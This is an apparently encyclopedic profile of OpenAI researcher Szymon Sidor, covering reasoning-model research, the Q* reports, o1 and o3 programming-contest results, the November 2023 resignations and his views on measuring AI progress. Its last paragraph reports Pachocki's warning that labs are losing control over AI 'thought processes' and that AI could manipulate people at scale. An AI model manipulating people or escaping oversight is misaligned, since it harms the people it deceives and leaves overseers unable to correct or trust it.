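Over many problems, steps that lead to correct answers become more common, whether or not a person would have written them. The reward comes only at the end, as in the sentence puzzle of Sidor's thesis. Pachocki said getting this to work took a lot of bug fixing and some insights from a couple of researchers. Eventually the models produced chains of thought that differed from the human ones they had started with but were still in readable English. Altman credits the first ideas behind this work to Sidor, Pachocki, Sutskever and "Lukasz", presumably the OpenAI researcher Łukasz Kaiser.

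### The reports about Q*

The public first heard a confused account of this line of research in November 2023. Just after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and then taken him back, The Information reported that the company had built a model called Q* that could solve maths problems it had not seen before. A follow-up article in The Information credits unnamed "senior OpenAI researchers", so it does not show whether Sidor was one of them. Altman's post is better evidence that Sidor took part in the early reasoning work, but it does not mention Q*.

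The name Q* suggests Q-learning, in which Q* usually stands for the best possible scores. Understanding AI guessed that the project combined a language model with a search through possible steps, like AlphaGo's, and perhaps with reinforcement learning. Q* may have been a forerunner of OpenAI's later reasoning models.

In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. They said the letter was one of several factors in Altman's dismissal. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. One source said Q* could do maths at the level of grade-school pupils.

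Little evidence supports the idea that Q* led to the dismissal. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported that the board never received a letter about Q*. According to 9to5Mac, a source told The Verge the same and added that research progress played no role in the firing.

### o1 and the programming contests

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In its published list of contributors, OpenAI named Sidor as one of seven people under "Leadership" for the reasoning research, along with Pachocki and Kaiser, which confirms that he had a senior role. The 21 names under a separate heading, "Foundational Contributors", include Sutskever's but not Sidor's. Nobody appears under both headings, so Sidor's absence from the second does not contradict Altman's account of the first ideas.

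He had a smaller part in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published in February 2025. He is one of six people credited with preparing the data, while Pachocki is listed among the leaders. The paper examines whether a reasoning model needs human-designed strategies to do well in programming contests or can learn its own.

The team compared o1 with o1-ioi, a version trained further on programming, and with early versions of o1's successor, o3. They simulated 12 Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended. A higher Codeforces rating means a stronger competitor, as in chess.

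| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a hand-designed strategy | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI also entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. The hand-designed strategy worked as follows:

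1. The team split each problem into the subtasks that earn separate points, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote random test inputs. The system ran every program on them and grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs.
3. It ranked the groups by a learned estimate of quality and by how their programs did on the tests. Each submission from a group lowered that group's rank, so the system did not waste its attempts on programs that behaved alike.
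4. It submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs chosen at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions for each problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it.

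When the team later gave o3 the same six problems, it scored 396 within the normal limit of 50 submissions. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the team submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce. During training, o3 had developed a way to check its work, an example of the self-developed methods that Pachocki described. It would write a slow, simple program that was easy to get right, then compare that program's output with the output of the fast program intended for submission.

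o3 had much more training than o1-ioi, and the team did not test it with the older strategy, so the result does not show that hand-designed strategies are useless. The high Codeforces rating also depended on choosing among far more attempts than a human contestant could make. The system produced 1,162 attempts at each problem, and a learned scoring function chose up to ten to submit. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 attempts were correct, but the system's first submission was still correct.

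OpenAI kept increasing the scale, much as Sidor and Pachocki had done with Dota 2. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that reinforcement learning kept improving with more computing, as pre-training had. In 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three of its developers discussed the result with Scientific American. Sidor said that about two years earlier, models had failed to multiply two four-digit numbers. Later in 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, by Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, reported reaching gold-medal level in the informatics olympiad with a model that anyone can download. The team grouped and ranked large numbers of programs, as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi.

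Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. By April 2026, Pachocki was discussing how to extend the method to longer tasks whose results are harder to check (Unsupervised Learning, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, 2026).

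## What is his position at OpenAI, and what has he said publicly?

Sidor is a Technical Fellow at OpenAI, a senior title for researchers. The Org listed him with that title by June 2025, after earlier posts as a member of technical staff and "Rapid Lead". In July 2025 the host of *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* introduced him as "one of just a handful" of people at OpenAI with the title. OpenAI simply calls him a researcher on its page for its August 2025 podcast, *Defining AGI and the road ahead*.

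In that podcast, the presenter asked both men what they do. Pachocki said he sets the research road map, which means deciding which technical path the company will bet on. Sidor answered "Random things," then explained that he mostly does "IC work", meaning research or engineering as an individual contributor rather than managing people. He said he also does a little leadership and tries to do whatever is most useful. He was half joking, but the description fits his mix of roles in the credits for OpenAI's reasoning work.

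All these descriptions date from 2025. No public account from 2026 seems to cover his job, so it may have changed since.

### Working with Pachocki

Sidor said in *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* that he and Pachocki were "more like colleagues" at school and became best friends only after they left. Pachocki remembers the friendship growing when both were about to move to the United States to study. The move felt like a leap of faith, and they reassured each other even though they were going to different universities. Sidor thinks joining OpenAI also brought them closer because it was such an emotional experience.

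Sidor remembers early OpenAI as a place where everyone had impostor syndrome. It had several famous researchers, and each seemed to feel inferior to the others. Lunches were often quiet because people were trying to think of something clever to say. He thought the research was similarly awkward, with people trying many directions at once, and that the company learned to focus over time. His interviewer, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, who had visited OpenAI in those years, recalled the Dota 2 project as one of its few long-term, focused efforts.

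For a long time, Pachocki and Sidor looked for problems that did not fit neatly into any team's work or were hard to convince others about. One was the flaw in the training data, which they fixed within days.

Sidor said that when they worked on such a problem, Pachocki would typically walk around the office or an apartment, thinking hard about how to study it, while Sidor would want to jump in, run something and get data. He wanted to "gather more bits to feed into the processing machine up here", he said, pointing at Pachocki's head. Both sometimes found the process frustrating because the next step was not always clear.

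Sidor called this division between a thinker and a doer only a first-order approximation. He said that Pachocki is also a great engineer and that "I sometimes think about research too", though he joked that this was not too often. The credits for the Dota 2 project support his caveat, since they list both men as having set its research direction.

Pachocki put more weight on temperament. He said that the hard part of solving a problem is often believing that a solution exists, and that Sidor's optimism and eagerness to get something going had made many of their projects possible. He said he was still trying to learn this from Sidor.

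On *Before AGI*, his podcast about artificial general intelligence, Mądry compared Sidor and Pachocki to Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, longtime engineering partners at Google, and said that the two had "made OpenAI great". Mądry was not a detached interviewer, since he had known Pachocki from before either of them worked at OpenAI and had resigned from the company on the same night as both guests in November 2023.

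### The resignations of November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI at the time and had the power to dismiss its chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman. The board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, according to DW's *Sam Altman* (2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily.

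Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a co-founder, learned in an eight-minute call that Altman was out and that he himself had lost his board seat. He said nobody gave him a reason for his removal, according to *The blip* (2026), The Verge's report from the legal battle between Elon Musk and Altman. He resigned the same day, and *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023) reported his departure that evening.

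Ilya Sutskever took questions at a hurried staff meeting. At least two employees asked him whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript that The Information obtained. The situation must have been awkward for Sidor and Pachocki, because Sutskever sat on the board but had also worked with both of them on reasoning models.

That night Sidor, Pachocki and Mądry resigned. The Information broke the news, citing several people with knowledge of the situation who said the three had told associates they had left. Pachocki was then director of research, and Mądry ran a team that assessed potential risks from AI. The article called Sidor a "seven-year researcher", which slightly overstates his time there, since he had joined around 2017. Polskie Radio's *Key Polish AI researchers leave OpenAI amidst leadership shake-up* (2023) reported the story the following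 evening but relied on other media. Altman provided better confirmation later that month when he wrote that the three had "rejoined".

Sidor's reasons for resigning are less certain. The Information, which did not quote him, described the departures as a sign of "immense disappointment" among some employees over Altman's dismissal, and also linked them to long-standing disagreements at OpenAI about safety.

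Sidor resigned on the Friday night, before Microsoft's research division for Altman and Brockman existed, so one retelling is wrong to say that the three resigned to follow Altman to Microsoft. The next morning, a group met at Altman's house to design a backup company called "Phoenix", according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, a summary of an interview with him. In The Verge's report, Brockman said that several people had quit alongside him and begun to plan a new company, and that a start-up inside Microsoft became an option later. Sidor may have been one of those people. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that the two sides negotiated over the weekend, the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, and Microsoft then announced the division.

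By mid-afternoon on Monday, more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman came back. Microsoft's new division was an obvious place for them to go. On Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, who was the only one of them from the old board (DW, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, 2023).

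Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November. In a message OpenAI published that day, Altman called "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander" exceptional talents and said he was happy to have them back. Sidor had therefore been gone for at most twelve days.

The board's statement gave no examples of what Altman had failed to tell it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, gave one in an interview the following year, saying the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and found that it did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. That finding makes a dispute over safety a less likely cause of the dismissal, but it doesn't show what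 the three researchers believed on the night they resigned.

One of the two guests on Mądry's podcast said that when "this was set up", probably meaning OpenAI's governance, the world was very different and everyone was just making their best guess. The transcript credits the remark to Pachocki, but it mixes up speakers elsewhere, so it could be Sidor's.

### Altman's tribute

In September 2025 Altman published a short post on his personal blog about Pachocki and Sidor, two people "that OpenAI would not be OpenAI without". He said they had not received enough public credit. He wrote that they combine research and engineering to solve impossible problems, and that OpenAI had not yet given them a problem they couldn't solve. He compared them to the great partnerships in research laboratories of the past, and said Pachocki had once called Sidor "indefatigable".

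The post is the strongest public praise Sidor has received, and it came from the head of the company that employs him. Altman also had a personal reason to be grateful, because the two men he praised had resigned within hours of his dismissal. The team's own paper supports what he wrote about Dota 2, but the GPT-4 credits list Sidor in a smaller role than Altman described. Altman wrote that the two had made significant progress on "new paradigms", but he did not say what these were, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

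In the post, Altman credited every achievement to Sidor and Pachocki jointly. He singled out one man only when he gave Pachocki's job title and when he used the word "indefatigable".

### How he judges progress

Sidor mostly speaks publicly about AI as a user and former contestant. He called his reaction to GPT-4 a "personal AGI moment", without claiming that the model met any definition of AGI. Deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, impressed him next. He found it useful because it could answer questions and rarely made things up. He was then impressed by models that could compete in programming contests.

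A few years before the podcast, Sidor and Pachocki discussed defining AGI more formally, as a system that could solve every problem at the mathematical olympiad. Sidor explained that a model that good at mathematics should be able to disrupt any field that people can describe mathematically. Pachocki said this was a somewhat harder milestone than the gold medal OpenAI's model had just reached, but that such tests were becoming less adequate measures of progress.

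He gave two reasons. First, models were reaching the level of the best human contestants, which left little room to measure further improvement. Second, developers had learned to train models that were much better at some tasks than others, for instance at mathematics than at writing. A higher score on one test therefore no longer reliably meant that a model had improved at everything, as it usually had with the early GPT models.

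Sidor worried that OpenAI's researchers choose tests that matter to people like themselves. The programming olympiad had been a big part of his life and many colleagues' lives, but he realised that it meant little to someone interested in history. The transcript attributes a related story to the host, but it is almost certainly Sidor's. He was excitedly telling a colleague about progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and she asked what the IMO was.

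He also suggested looking at how people use ChatGPT. People bring it all sorts of tasks, including many that no researcher would think to test, so their use of it "helps keep us honest". He said this measure had many pitfalls but didn't list them. One is that people may keep using a chatbot because it is cheap, familiar or pleasant, even when its answers are wrong. OpenAI also profits when people use ChatGPT more.

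Pachocki raised a different objection. He expected AI systems to start using far more computing power than any one customer would pay for, to produce technology that could benefit many people. A single discovery of this kind could matter a great deal and barely affect the number of ChatGPT users. He thought the most important measure was whether AI could automate the discovery of new technology.

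They also differed slightly on education. Sidor hoped ChatGPT would make it easier for pupils to go far beyond the curriculum, as he had done at school, which is hard without the right mentor. Pachocki agreed that it could explain things well, but said their teacher had mainly given them emotional support and space, which would be hard for AI alone to provide.

### From 3% to 20%

Sidor has said he saw no reason to doubt that AI's economic impact would be 10% in a year and 20% in two. He was annoyed by headlines that said the impact was "only like 3% or 5%" and concluded that progress was slowing or that people were overhyping the technology. Ten years earlier, he said, the figure would have been something like 0.00001%.

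He is right that a small number can still be growing fast. Going from 0.00001% to 3% in ten years means growing 300,000-fold, or about 3.5 times a year on average. Another year at that rate would take 3% to between 10% and 11%, close to his forecast, and a second would take it to about 37%, so his 20% allows for a considerable slowdown. But he made up the starting figure on the spot to illustrate his point, so the calculation shows only that his numbers are roughly consistent.

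More importantly, he never said what the 3% was a percentage of. If he meant that AI had made the economy 3% larger than it would otherwise have been, then for every 100 the economy would have produced without AI, it would produce 103 that year, 110 the next and 120 the year after. Those are rises of 6.8% and 9.1% on top of ordinary growth. Rich countries normally grow by around 2% a year, so this would be an extraordinary boom.

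If the 3% meant the share of working hours in which people use AI, the forecast would be much less dramatic, because that share could rise to 10% if more people used a chatbot at work, even if they produced hardly anything extra. The first of his two dates, August 2026, has passed, but nobody can say whether he was right without knowing which quantity he meant.

His evidence also came from what the models could do. To affect the economy, they have to be useful in ordinary jobs as well, and companies have to change how they work. The podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, pointed out that even the arrival of the internet is hard to find on a graph of the economy. Mayne's point supports Sidor's case against the headlines, since an important technology may barely show up in the statistics, but it is also a reason to doubt that the figure would triple in a year.

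Pachocki has since made much darker public statements. *Polak z OpenAI bije na alarm* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) reports that in September 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he warned that laboratories were losing control over the "thought processes" of AI and that AI could manipulate people on a massive scale. He also wrote in an essay that he feared nobody was prepared, which *Nikt nie jest przygotowany* (Money.pl, 2026) quoted that November. Sidor is not known to have commented on these warnings, and his long friendship with Pachocki is not evidence that he agrees with them.
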